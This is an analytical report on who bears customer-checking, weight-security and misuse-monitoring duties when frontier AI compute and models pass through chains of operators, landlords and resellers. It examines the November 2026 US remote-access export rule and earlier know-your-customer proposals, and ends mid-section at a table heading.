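# Who carries safety obligations when frontier AI compute and models are hosted through chains of intermediaries

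## The firms between a chip maker or AI developer and the final user

Frontier models, which are AI models at or near the most capable of their time, need a great deal of compute, the processing power of specialised AI chips. Few users own such chips, and many frontier developers do not own enough, so they rent, often from a firm that itself rents part of what it sells. Four or five other firms, or intermediaries, may stand between the company that designs a chip or trains a model and the person who finally uses it. At least one of them is often in a third country, where neither the chip maker or developer nor the user is based.

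Governments and developers want some firm in the chain to know who the final customer is, guard the model against theft and notice harmful use. Deciding which firm should do this is hard, partly because outsiders know little about how the firms connect. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 for ties between AI organisations. Starting from 36 model developers, they found about 9,700 organisations. They treat the result as a network rather than a line, since a company may supply another in one deal and buy from it in the next. Their map leaves out private deals, but firms mostly use private contracts to agree who checks a customer and who reports misuse.

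### The compute chain

The compute chain begins with a chip designer, most often the US company Nvidia. According to Nvidia's *Segment Information*, part of its annual filing for fiscal 2026, its direct customers include distributors, server makers and the system integrators who assemble machines, along with some cloud companies and model developers. Other users of its chips are indirect customers, whose purchases Nvidia has to estimate. It estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan, where many server makers are based, ultimately came from buyers in the United States and Europe.

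The servers go to an operator, the firm that runs the chips and sells access to them. An operator that specialises in AI chips is called a "neocloud". One of the largest is CoreWeave, and nine of the ten leading model providers use its cloud, according to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*.

Some operators own their buildings, but many rent from a landlord that supplies space, power and cooling and does not run the tenant's chips. *Who Owns What Inside an AI Data Center (And How to Tell)* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) compares the building to an unfurnished apartment. The equipment can cost more than the building. The newsletter cites a forecast by the property firm JLL of about $1.2 trillion of new data-centre property between 2026 and 2030, plus $1 trillion to $2 trillion of computer equipment to go inside it. Another company may install the machines. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI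 for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) treats these integrators as separate from the hosts who make the machines available. The distinction matters for security because installers handle the hardware directly.

The operator can sell to the final customer itself, or to a reseller, which buys access and sells it on.

One such chain runs through Sines, on the Atlantic coast of Portugal. The landlord, Start Campus, announced that the British operator Nscale would install 12,600 Nvidia chips in the campus's first building. Nscale (2026) has since announced more than 66,000 newer chips at the same campus, starting in late 2027. Laxmidas (2026) reported in *Start Campus in Sines to add 66,000 AI chips for Microsoft* that all of this capacity is for Microsoft, which will use it to serve its own customers. A German company that rents AI capacity from Microsoft could therefore end up using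 American chips that a British firm runs in a Portuguese building, and Microsoft might be the only supplier named in its contract.

### The model chain

A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A developer can keep the weights on machines it controls and sell access directly. It can also offer the model through a model platform, a service in which a cloud company sells the developer's model to its own customers. For example, Amazon's cloud customers can use Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's Bedrock. A reseller may buy access from the platform and sell it on. An application builder then puts the model inside a product for the final user. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) gives the chat service Character.AI as an example of such a product, and adds that the large cloud companies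 often supply the services in between as well.

The compute and model supply chains meet in the data centre. A model platform may rent chips from an operator that itself rents the building. The weights of a frontier model can then be stored in a building owned by neither the developer nor the company selling the model.

### Why the chains arise

Cen and colleagues give specialisation as the general reason: firms that concentrate on one part of the work do it more efficiently. Frontier compute also has more specific reasons, most obviously money. For one site in Ward County, Texas, Nscale arranged loans of up to $1.85 billion through a company set up to borrow for that site. Nscale leases the campus from Ionic Digital, a bitcoin miner, and the customer is again Microsoft. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $860.3 million of the rent over the first five years, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale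 Secures $3 Billion Debt Package for US AI Data Centers*, so the chip maker, at the other end of the chain from the customer, also has a stake in whether Nscale can pay its landlord. AI developers have made even larger commitments. Anthropic has signed $530 billion of data-centre leasing deals, according to The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint*, and its August 2026 agreement with Nscale alone was worth $45 billion, according to DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal*.

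Power is the next constraint, because a firm that wants capacity soon has to go where somebody already holds a grid connection and a permit. The Information's *Desperation to Get Data Centers Online Is Reshaping Companies' Bargaining Power* describes separate companies that secure land and power, build and operate the sites, lend the money, and buy the capacity. WilmerHale's *Data Center Outsourcing* (2026) points out that customers often pay for something that does not yet exist and depend on permits, construction and other people's infrastructure. In October 2026 Microsoft left an agreement with Nscale for a site at Loughton, in England. Observador's *Microsoft abandona acordo com Nscale para centro de dados de IA* (2026) cites the local network company as saying that the site will have no electricity before the 2030s. *Microsoft deixa projeto de datacenter com Nscale no Reino Unido* (Andrade,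 2026) cites an unnamed source as saying that the plans for Sines still stood.

Sines also benefits from being in the European Union. EU law restricts sending personal data abroad, so customers who process their data inside the Union avoid some legal trouble. European governments and companies also want to depend less on data centres in the United States, and The Energy Mag's *Nscale Expands Microsoft AI Deal With 66,000 Rubin GPUs in Portugal* (2026) connects this demand with the growth of large European sites. Resellers and model platforms offer a simpler kind of market access, since they already have customers, local staff and billing systems.

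Some customers use intermediaries to get around US export rules. A company barred from buying advanced chips may still be able to rent them in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, gave this as its reason for the remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 (BIS, 2026).

### The three duties

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks began as a defence against money laundering and terrorist financing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes them as a way to verify who clients are and what they intend before giving them access to something sensitive. A full check identifies the customer, verifies the identity, finds the owners and keeps the information current. Finding the owners takes the most work. A customer may have its office in one country and its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership,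 in another. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that under the new US rule, the location of the parent's headquarters can determine whether a licence is needed.

Weight security means protecting a model's weights from theft or copying. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how cloud companies and their customers usually divide this work. The cloud company is responsible for the premises, the hardware and the network. The customer, here the model developer, is responsible for its own data, its staff and who may log in. Heim and colleagues are describing a cloud company that both owns and operates its data centres. When the company rents a data centre instead, the guards may work for one firm and the engineers who update the servers for another.

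Misuse monitoring means examining how customers use a service in order to detect and stop harmful or forbidden use. A firm that rents out bare chips can look at patterns of activity, while a firm that runs a model for others can look at users' prompts and the model's answers.

### Who can see and control what

The operator can observe the machines more closely than any other firm in the compute chain. Heim and colleagues, who interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of several, found that operators already record names, payment details and internet addresses, as well as how much hardware each account uses and for how long. The billed hours are more reliable than the identifying information, because they are hard to fake and a customer can fake much of the rest.

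The operator can use those hours to calculate the most computation the customer could have done, by multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each and the length of the rental. Someone who rents 1,000 chips for 30 days, each running at up to 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, can have run at most about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The operator can probably also distinguish large-scale training from the everyday running of a finished model, since the two load the chips and the network differently. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, a classifier told AI workloads of ten designs apart with 95% accuracy. They doubt that this result would hold in a commercial data centre, and add that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

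The operator does not normally see the customer's code and data, including weights and prompts. These are on its machines, but cloud companies design their services so that staff do not inspect them.

In the table, "customer" means the party at the end of the chain. The operator's row follows Heim and colleagues. Most of the other rows are inferences from what each firm sells and handles, and a contract can change any of them.

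| Link | Customer's identity | Customer's owners | Compute used | Weights | Prompts | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | No, knows its direct buyers | No | No | No | No | Future supply |
| Server maker or distributor | No, knows its own buyer | No | No | No | No | Undelivered orders |
| Landlord | No, knows its tenant | No | Roughly, for the whole tenant, from power draw | No, but controls entry to the building | No | Power, cooling and entry, for the whole tenant |
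| Operator | Only if it sells direct | Only if it sells direct and asks | Yes, for each account | On its machines, normally uninspected | On its machines, normally uninspected | Any account |
| Compute reseller | Yes, as the customer states it | Only if it asks | Yes | No | No | Its own customers' accounts |
| Model developer | Only if it sells direct | Only if it sells direct and asks | On its own service | Yes | On its own service; elsewhere by contract | Its own service; elsewhere by contract |
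| Model platform | Only if it sells direct | Only if it sells direct and asks | Yes, for each account | Holds a copy | Yes, if it keeps or scans them | Any account, or the model |
| Model reseller | Yes, if it sells to the user | Only if it asks | Yes | No | If they pass through its servers | Its own customers' accounts |
| Application builder | Yes, as the user states it | Rarely asks | For its own users | No | Yes | Its own users' accounts |

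The owners column is the emptiest because no firm learns who owns a customer without asking, and the firm best placed to ask is the one that could lose the sale. The compute column is also weak when an operator sells through a reseller. The operator can reliably count hours only for the reseller's whole account, so it may not be able to tell twenty small customers from one large one.

US export controls continue to apply to a chip after it leaves the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* warns landlords in other countries that they may be liable for restricted chips or sanctioned users in their buildings, even when these arrive through a subtenant. The law firm advises landlords to ask who owns and uses the machines, and to write a right of termination into the lease. This is cautious advice written for clients,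 but it still leaves the landlord relying on the tenant to be honest about things the landlord cannot observe. A reseller, meanwhile, may own no chips and hold no weights. It answers first to the law of the country where it is registered, and regulators in the chip maker's country or the data centre's country may have little power over it. The firm that knows the customer, the firm that can shut down the machines and the firm that a particular government can regulate may therefore be three separate companies.

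*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes a related argument about AI systems in general. Developers know how a model tends to fail but not how people will use it, while users know how they will use it but not how it tends to fail. A law that put the whole burden on either would therefore make them liable for matters outside their knowledge and control. This seems right as an objection to giving one firm every duty, but it has less force against giving a firm a single duty such as checking a customer's identity, because a reseller can look up a customer in a company register without understanding the model.

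Some chains don't have these gaps. Google designs AI chips, runs data centres, trains its own models and sells access to them. When a customer buys from it directly, Google fills most of the roles in the table, though it still has to find out who owns the customer.

### An invented chain

A simple example helps compare the rules. D, a US developer, wants to offer its frontier model to customers in another region. It places a copy of the weights with O, an operator in a third country, whose Nvidia chips are in a building owned by L, a landlord. O sells time on its chips and access to D's model. R, a reseller, buys both and sells them to its own customers, including C, which has not disclosed its parent company.

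D has a contract with O, but none with L, R or C. L has a lease with O and does not know about the others. C gave R a company name, an email address and a payment card, and R did not ask for more. O's records show C's use as part of R's.

Suppose C starts doing something alarming. L could cut the power, but that would also take down D's model and everyone else on O's chips. D could withdraw its model from O, but C would still have the chips. O could close R's account, but that would also cut off all of R's other customers. Only R can cut off C alone, and it would lose a paying customer by doing so.

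## Who needs the licence under the US remote-access rule of November 2026

For most of the history of cloud computing, a company that could not buy a controlled American computer could still rent one abroad. In January 2009 BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that selling computing capacity through a grid or cloud fell outside the Export Administration Regulations, the main body of US export rules. It repeated this view in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients. BIS similarly took the view that a foreigner could use a program on an American server without an export taking place, if they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

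BIS wrote the first opinion more than thirteen years before it began to restrict AI chips. From October 2022 it tightened the limits on shipping such chips to China several times but did not change the opinions. A data centre in a third country could therefore sell a Chinese company time on chips that nobody could legally ship to that company without a licence.

### Guidance and a bill before the rule

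A Chinese company could also try to buy the chips through a foreign subsidiary, and BIS dealt with that first. In November 2023 it began to require a licence for supplying advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The requirement applied wherever the subsidiary was located.

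In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which moved this requirement into another part of the regulations. The rule would have sorted countries into three tiers, and Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* lists limiting China's use of data centres abroad among its purposes. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. At the same time, BIS issued a policy statement warning that a supplier of rented compute might need a licence if it knew that a foreign data centre would use its chips to train a model for a Chinese company and that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Few suppliers would know this, so ordinary commercial renting continued.

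Dropping the Diffusion Rule also cast doubt on the requirement for subsidiaries, which now sat in a provision that BIS had promised not to enforce. Companies asked whether it still applied, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that on 31 May 2026 BIS said it did, for Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. In the meantime, hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* attributes that estimate to one unnamed industry source who spoke to Reuters.

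The May 2026 guidance did not oblige data centres to stop using chips that had arrived without the right licence, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*. It also did not cover renting. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could not take delivery of the chips unless its supplier had a licence, but it could rent the same chips from another company there without anyone needing a licence.

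The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The bill would let BIS control a foreign company's access to a chip over a network, much as it already controls shipment of the chip. It was not yet law in early December 2026, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) listed it among measures still on the way. Some Chinese companies tried to reserve capacity abroad in November for fear that the bill would gain support, according to a Reuters report based on three unnamed people and summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026).

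The administration acted before the Senate did. BIS released its rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law to skip the usual advance notice and consultation. The public can still comment until 19 January 2027, so details may change. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written by anyone other than BIS. BIS still has to interpret much of the rule's wording.

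### The test in section 744.24

The core of the rule is a new section of the export regulations, 15 CFR 744.24, which makes the need for a licence depend on who will use the chip remotely. Export lawyers call this an end-use control. The licence is still for moving the chip, which can mean exporting it from the United States, reexporting it from one foreign country to another, or transferring it to a new user or a new use inside a foreign country. The section does not make renting out a chip an export, and Wiley regards it as narrowing the old opinions without overturning them.

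The section covers advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, which the US control list classifies under 3A090 and 4A090, together with related products, software and technology. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processor, has its own entry and is exempt. US rules usually don't apply to foreign-made products if American parts make up only a small share of their value. Morrison Foerster points out that this allowance does not apply here, so a server built in Taiwan around a covered American chip needs a licence on the same terms as the chip.

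The supplier must have "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that the items will go into a data centre of the kind the section describes. The regulations define knowledge to include both certainty of a fact and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS can infer such awareness when a firm consciously disregards facts it has or wilfully avoids learning them.

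According to the preamble to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the data centre must provide "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power". The word "indirect" appears to cover compute that an operator sells through a reseller.

**The customer.** The access must be "to or for" a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. A Singapore company with a parent in Shenzhen meets the test, but a German company with an office in Shanghai does not. Hong Kong counts as part of China.

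Access becomes significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip performance in US export rules, summed over the chips. The limit applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as networked facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. It is less clear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all Chinese customers together, because the preamble refers to "an entity" in one passage and to "companies" in others, so a careful operator would count all its Chinese customers together.

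**Later changes.** A data centre may have no Chinese customers when its chips arrive but take some on later. If their access passes the limit, the change counts as a new transfer, even if the firm that now holds the chips had no part in the original sale.

**Existing services.** Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The preamble does not specify a fine for this, and the threat seems aimed at operators that will want more chips.

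No licence is needed for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. But the same chips can run a recommender one week and train a language model the next, and some companies, such as ByteDance, do both. An operator relying on this exception would have to trust the customer's description or use the kind of workload classifier whose accuracy Heim and colleagues doubted.

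The section covers data centres in any foreign country, though some early coverage, including Johnson's, described it as covering those in embargoed countries. A sale of chips between American firms for a data centre in Texas is not an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country. Nanos and colleagues observe that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act could cover such use, since it concerns foreign users' access rather than the movement of chips.

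### What the threshold amounts to

BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it is processing. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,824. A Chinese customer can therefore use 758 H100s, with a total TPP of 11,994,592, without triggering the rule. A 759th would raise the total to 12,010,416, which is over the limit.

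Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips perform about 2,500 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives each a TPP of 40,000, so 300 of them reach the limit of 12 million. Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72 with a combined TPP of 2.88 million, so four racks stay under the limit and five exceed it. Five racks is a small installation by industry standards. If each of the 12,600 chips in the first building at Sines had a TPP of 40,000, the building would hold 504 million, or 42 times the limit.

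The limit restricts how much compute a customer can use at once, but not for how long. At full speed, 758 H100s could perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about five months, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than this carries systemic risk. Real training runs reach perhaps a third of peak speed, so the job would take about fifteen months. The largest training runs have used more than ten times as much compute, so the limit would be a serious obstacle to a frontier developer that needs all its compute in one place. It leaves a good deal of room for a company training a smaller model or running a finished one for a modest number of users.

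A customer can also rent more compute without triggering the licence requirement by using several suppliers. Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 H100s from one operator and 400 from an unrelated one. Their combined total processing performance is 12.7 million, but neither data centre passes 6.4 million and nothing links the two. The customer could not easily use all 800 chips for a single training run, because training depends on fast connections between chips, but it could easily run separate jobs on each half.

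### Who must apply

If a Chinese customer is involved before the chips are delivered, whoever exports, reexports or transfers them must apply for the licence. This may be Nvidia, a server maker or a distributor. If the customer becomes involved after delivery, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) places the duty on "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". BIS will decide applications case by case, which is milder than the presumption of denial that for years governed applications to ship advanced chips to China.

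A second part of the rule can require a licence regardless of who the final customer is. It covers advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments, which Stan says it must do monthly.

### The rule applied to the invented chain

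Suppose that C, the customer in the invented chain, now rents 1,000 H100s from O through R, the reseller. The chips' aggregate TPP is 15.8 million. Suppose also that C's undisclosed parent is in Shenzhen and that O's country is not one of the five.

| Firm | Does it need a licence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier that shipped the chips to O | Not for past deliveries; yes for the next one if it has learned about C | The test concerns what the supplier knew at the time |
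| O, the operator | Yes, if it knows or has reason to know about C's parent | It runs the data centre and provides the compute, though indirectly |
| L, the landlord | Probably not | It owns the building but transfers no chips |
| R, the reseller | Probably not | It sells access and holds no chips |
| D, the developer | No | It supplies a model and not chips |
| C, the customer | No | It receives access and moves nothing |

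O is the only firm in the chain with a clear duty to apply for a licence, but it is poorly placed to know that it has this duty because its records show R, not C. R, which deals with C and could ask who owns it, is unlikely to need a licence. The phrase "other party making the transfer" might be stretched to cover a reseller that rents whole machines and decides who gets them, but it is an unnatural fit for a firm that never has the chips.

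L's position is less secure than the table suggests. The preamble refers to the "owner" of the data centre, and L owns the building. But the words that follow imply that the owner must also be making the transfer, and it is hard to see how a landlord could transfer machines that belong to its tenant. L could still be liable under an older provision, General Prohibition Ten, which forbids anyone to store, finance, use or service a controlled item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. Unlike the licence requirement, this provision applies to every firm that handles or houses the chips, so R and L are both safer if they don't know of any violation.

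The rule could disrupt D's supply even if D has done nothing wrong. As Morrison Foerster describes the section, it applies to chips that will be used in a data centre serving Chinese customers above the limit, whichever customer the chips are for. C's 1,000 chips could therefore make a licence necessary for the next delivery to O, even if O ordered it for D. D has no contract with C and no way of knowing that its supply depends on C. This reading fits the firm's advice that operators consider separating the compute that serves Chinese-owned customers from the rest.

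The result is less certain if C rents no chips and only sends questions to D's model. O's chips are working "for" C in an ordinary sense, but C does not control them, and the model answers many customers on the same machines. BIS would need to convert a month of questions into TPP. D has less exposure than before, because the November rule also formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights.

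### Knowledge, past rentals and costs

A licence requirement that depends on knowledge can give firms a reason not to ask questions. If R had checked C's ownership and told O, O would need a licence and might lose the business, but O can continue without one if R says nothing.

The definition of knowledge already covers wilful avoidance, and under guidance in the export regulations, firms should not "self-blind" by cutting off information that would normally reach them. The preamble also requires data centres, foreign chip foundries and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", including on direct or indirect ownership by companies in the listed places. An operator that rents 1,000 chips to an unknown reseller without asking any questions will struggle to persuade BIS that it had no reason to suspect anything.

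These answers work well against an operator that looks away, but they do less about one that asks and gets a false or careless reply. The same guidance lets an exporter rely on what a customer tells it when there are no warning signs and no express rule requires more. If R signs a statement that none of its customers has a Chinese parent, O has a respectable defence, even if R never checked. BIS was stricter in its January 2026 rule on selling certain chips to China (Federal Register, 2026), which makes it a condition of the sale that the recipient use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A recipient that skips the checks breaks the condition even if no forbidden customer turns up, whereas an operator that never needed a licence under section 744.24 is not bound by any such condition.

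Morrison Foerster writes that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. Operators have a fair complaint if BIS now treats those arrangements as doubtful. Under two advisory opinions, selling capacity was outside the regulations, and BIS left those opinions in force through four years of new chip controls. BIS's best reply is that the opinions never permitted anyone to supply chips to a Chinese-owned company, which the 2023 requirement covered wherever the company was. This is persuasive where a Chinese subsidiary owned the chips, but much weaker where it rented time on somebody else's. A lawyer could argue either side where a Chinese company leased an entire cluster for its sole use over several years. The 90-day clause suggests that BIS is being somewhat cautious, since it puts pressure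 on operators through their future supply and does not penalise them for past rentals.

The costs have fallen heavily on third countries. Nanos and colleagues pass on reports that Nvidia asked the firms that build its AI servers to stop sending them to the listed countries in Southeast Asia, that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not deliver servers already ordered, and that banks paused loans for related projects. Operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. Nanos's firm, SemiAnalysis, counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Most of this evidence is second-hand, and it mixes the effects of section 744.24 with those of the five-country licence and the scandal over which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly lost his job. But the rule itself clearly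 treats operators unequally, because a Malaysian operator must wait for a licence to receive chips that an American cloud company can bring into Malaysia without one.

Supporters of the rule reply that the controls were failing in third countries. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule an important step against loopholes that China had exploited for years (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. They note that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records sending there. Part of that gap arises because China counts where a server was made and Taiwan counts where it was first sent, and the figures include servers without AI chips. Their stronger evidence is that servers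 passing through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines.

All of this is evidence of smuggling, which is a reason to license shipments to the five countries. It provides little evidence on whether renting chips to Chinese companies, which section 744.24 covers, was doing damage. The argument for that section is that a ban on buying chips achieves little if the same company can use the same chips over the internet. That argument is sound, but it supports controlling rentals wherever the chips are, and the rule still allows Chinese companies to rent chips located in Texas.

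## Checking the customer when a reseller stands in between

Under section 744.24, whether O needs a licence depends on who owns C, so someone has to find out. Banks have long had to answer such questions about people who open accounts, and the main proposals for compute borrow their procedure. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts it to cloud companies. The table lists the usual steps and what O learns from them when its customer is R, the reseller.

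| Step | What the seller does | What O learns by checking R |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Takes the customer's name, registration papers, directors and intended use | R's details, with "resale" as the intended use |
| Verify | Compares these with company registers and identity documents | R exists |
| Find the owners | Follows shareholdings up to whoever is in control | Who owns R |
| Screen | Looks for the customer and its owners on sanctions and export lists | R is not on a list |
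| Monitor | Watches for new owners, or for use that does not fit the stated purpose | The combined use of all R's customers |
| Report | Tells the government about high-risk customers | Whether R itself is high-risk |

O can do all of this properly and still know nothing about C. Resale weakens monitoring most. An operator that sells direct may notice that a company which rented chips to run a finished model has started to train a new one. But almost any pattern of use is consistent with resale, so the same change in a reseller's account is much less informative.

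R could take C through the same six steps, but it has less reason to do them well, and O cannot easily tell whether it did. R may also sell to another reseller. If there are three resellers in a chain and each independently passes on the right answer 90% of the time, the operator gets the right answer about 73% of the time.

### How banks treat their customers' customers

A foreign bank with no branch in the United States can still make dollar payments by opening a correspondent account at an American bank. If the foreign bank lets other banks use that account for their customers, the account is "nested", and the American bank may handle a payment for someone three institutions away.

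Under international standards, the American bank must assess the foreign bank, including its reputation, supervision and customer checks, but generally need not identify the foreign bank's customer. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, confirmed this in 2016 guidance, when many banks were closing correspondent accounts to avoid the risk. The foreign bank has dealt with the customer and holds the customer's documents, which its supervisor can inspect. A correspondent bank that handles millions of payments could not repeat every check, and would probably stop serving some countries if it had to.

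When the foreign bank's customers can use the correspondent account directly, the correspondent must also satisfy itself that the foreign bank has checked those customers and can hand over the information on request. For some higher-risk foreign banks, US law also requires the correspondent to take reasonable steps to learn about the other banks that use the account. If a foreign bank ignores an American subpoena for its records, the US government can order the American bank to close the account within ten business days.

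Resold compute looks more like the direct-use account, because C's programs run on O's machines. By that standard, O would have to make sure that R had checked C and could produce the records, but would not have to check C itself. The comparison is weaker on supervision, because a foreign bank needs a licence that its supervisor can revoke, whereas in most countries any registered company can resell compute. O would therefore be relying on checks that no supervisor had inspected. Telephone regulators have had a similar problem with small carriers, and some now require a carrier to know the provider that passes it a call.

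### A proposal from 2023

When Egan and Heim wrote, US cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced chips. They proposed a full check for any customer whose total computation would reach roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were then among the leading models. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, so the rule would have applied to only a handful of projects. Cloud companies could use billing records to trigger warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off any customer that reached it without a completed check.

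The operator would also keep records and tell the government about customers that matched a "high-risk" profile. Warning signs might include an owner in a country of concern, money from an unclear source, or a request for far more compute than the leading models needed.

Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers, arguing that an operator can end a rental at any time, whereas the United States cannot recall a chip once it has reached China. They proposed requiring a licence only for large rentals to companies on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties that nobody may supply with controlled goods without a licence. In November 2026 BIS chose a much wider test, based on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

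Resellers get little attention in the scheme. Egan and Heim suggest that a provider investigate "sublessors" where relevant, but the threshold still applies to use by account, because that is what the provider can count. If R has twenty customers, each using 5% of the threshold, R's account reaches the limit although none of its customers has come close. C could buy a third of the threshold amount through each of three resellers, R and two others, that all use different operators. C would then have enough for a GPT-4-sized project while staying below even the first warning level at each operator.

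### The US proposal of January 2024

The next attempt, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), came from the government and dealt with resellers directly. It covered "infrastructure as a service", which means rented servers on which customers run their own software. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, using them for an attack and quickly moving to others. Some rented through foreign resellers that might keep no record of the hackers' identities, which left investigators with no useful records to demand.

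The Commerce Department's proposal would have required US providers to run a customer identification programme for their foreign customers. Companies that had commented on an earlier notice reported no common practice for identifying customers, though providers normally asked for an email address and a means of payment. According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, the new programmes would also have checked foreign owners who held at least 25% of a customer or had substantial control over it. Providers and resellers would have had to certify their compliance every year, according to Akin's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements*.

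A US provider would also have had to make its foreign resellers verify their own customers. The provider would have had to report to the Commerce Department when it knew that a transaction could let a foreigner train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers would have sent the same kind of report to the provider, which would have passed it on. A provider would have had to stop supplying any reseller that refused to comply. The department would have decided which technical features made a model reportable. It could also have exempted a provider or reseller with a good enough programme against abuse.

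If O were American, the proposal would have required it to make R identify C. But O is based in a third country and only its chips are American, so the proposal would not have applied to it. Even with an American O, there would have been a gap further down the chain, because the proposal defined a foreign reseller as a foreign person with an account at a US provider. Taken literally, this leaves out a second reseller that buys from R. R would have had to identify that reseller, but nobody would have had to identify its customers.

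The proposal does not appear to have become law by December 2026. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025, and there is no sign of a final rule since. The proposal has also lost part of its legal basis. Its duties on foreign resellers and training runs came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The basic identity check rests on a different order, which Trump signed in January 2021 and did not revoke.

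### Customer checks as a condition of buying chips

A government can reach operators abroad by attaching conditions to the chips they buy. The US Bureau of Industry and Security did this for sales to China in its January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The rule covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as Nvidia's H200. The exporter applies for the licence, but the "ultimate consignee", the firm abroad that finally receives the chips, is responsible for the customer checks.

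The exporter must send BIS a description of the consignee's procedures. It must also list the intended remote users located in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The exporter can get the names from the consignee or from any other party to the transaction that knows them, which could include a reseller.

More conditions apply if the consignee rents out the chips. It may not transfer the weights of a model trained on them to any user not listed on the licence unless BIS agrees. It also may not give forbidden users, such as military ones, direct or indirect remote access to such a model.

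This arrangement gives the duty to the firm that runs the machines, and does so before delivery, while the exporter can still withhold the chips. The rule requires an outside laboratory in the United States to test a sample of each shipment of chips, but it doesn't require independent testing of the customer checks. BIS receives only a description of those checks that the consignee has given to the exporter. BIS says that it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of what applicants certify, by any method it thinks appropriate. These conditions also apply only to chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau, so they would not help with O, which is in a third country.

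### Ownership and sales tests

Once a seller knows who owns the customer, it needs a test for whether those owners matter. BIS and the companies use different tests.

| Test | What it measures | Position in December 2026 |
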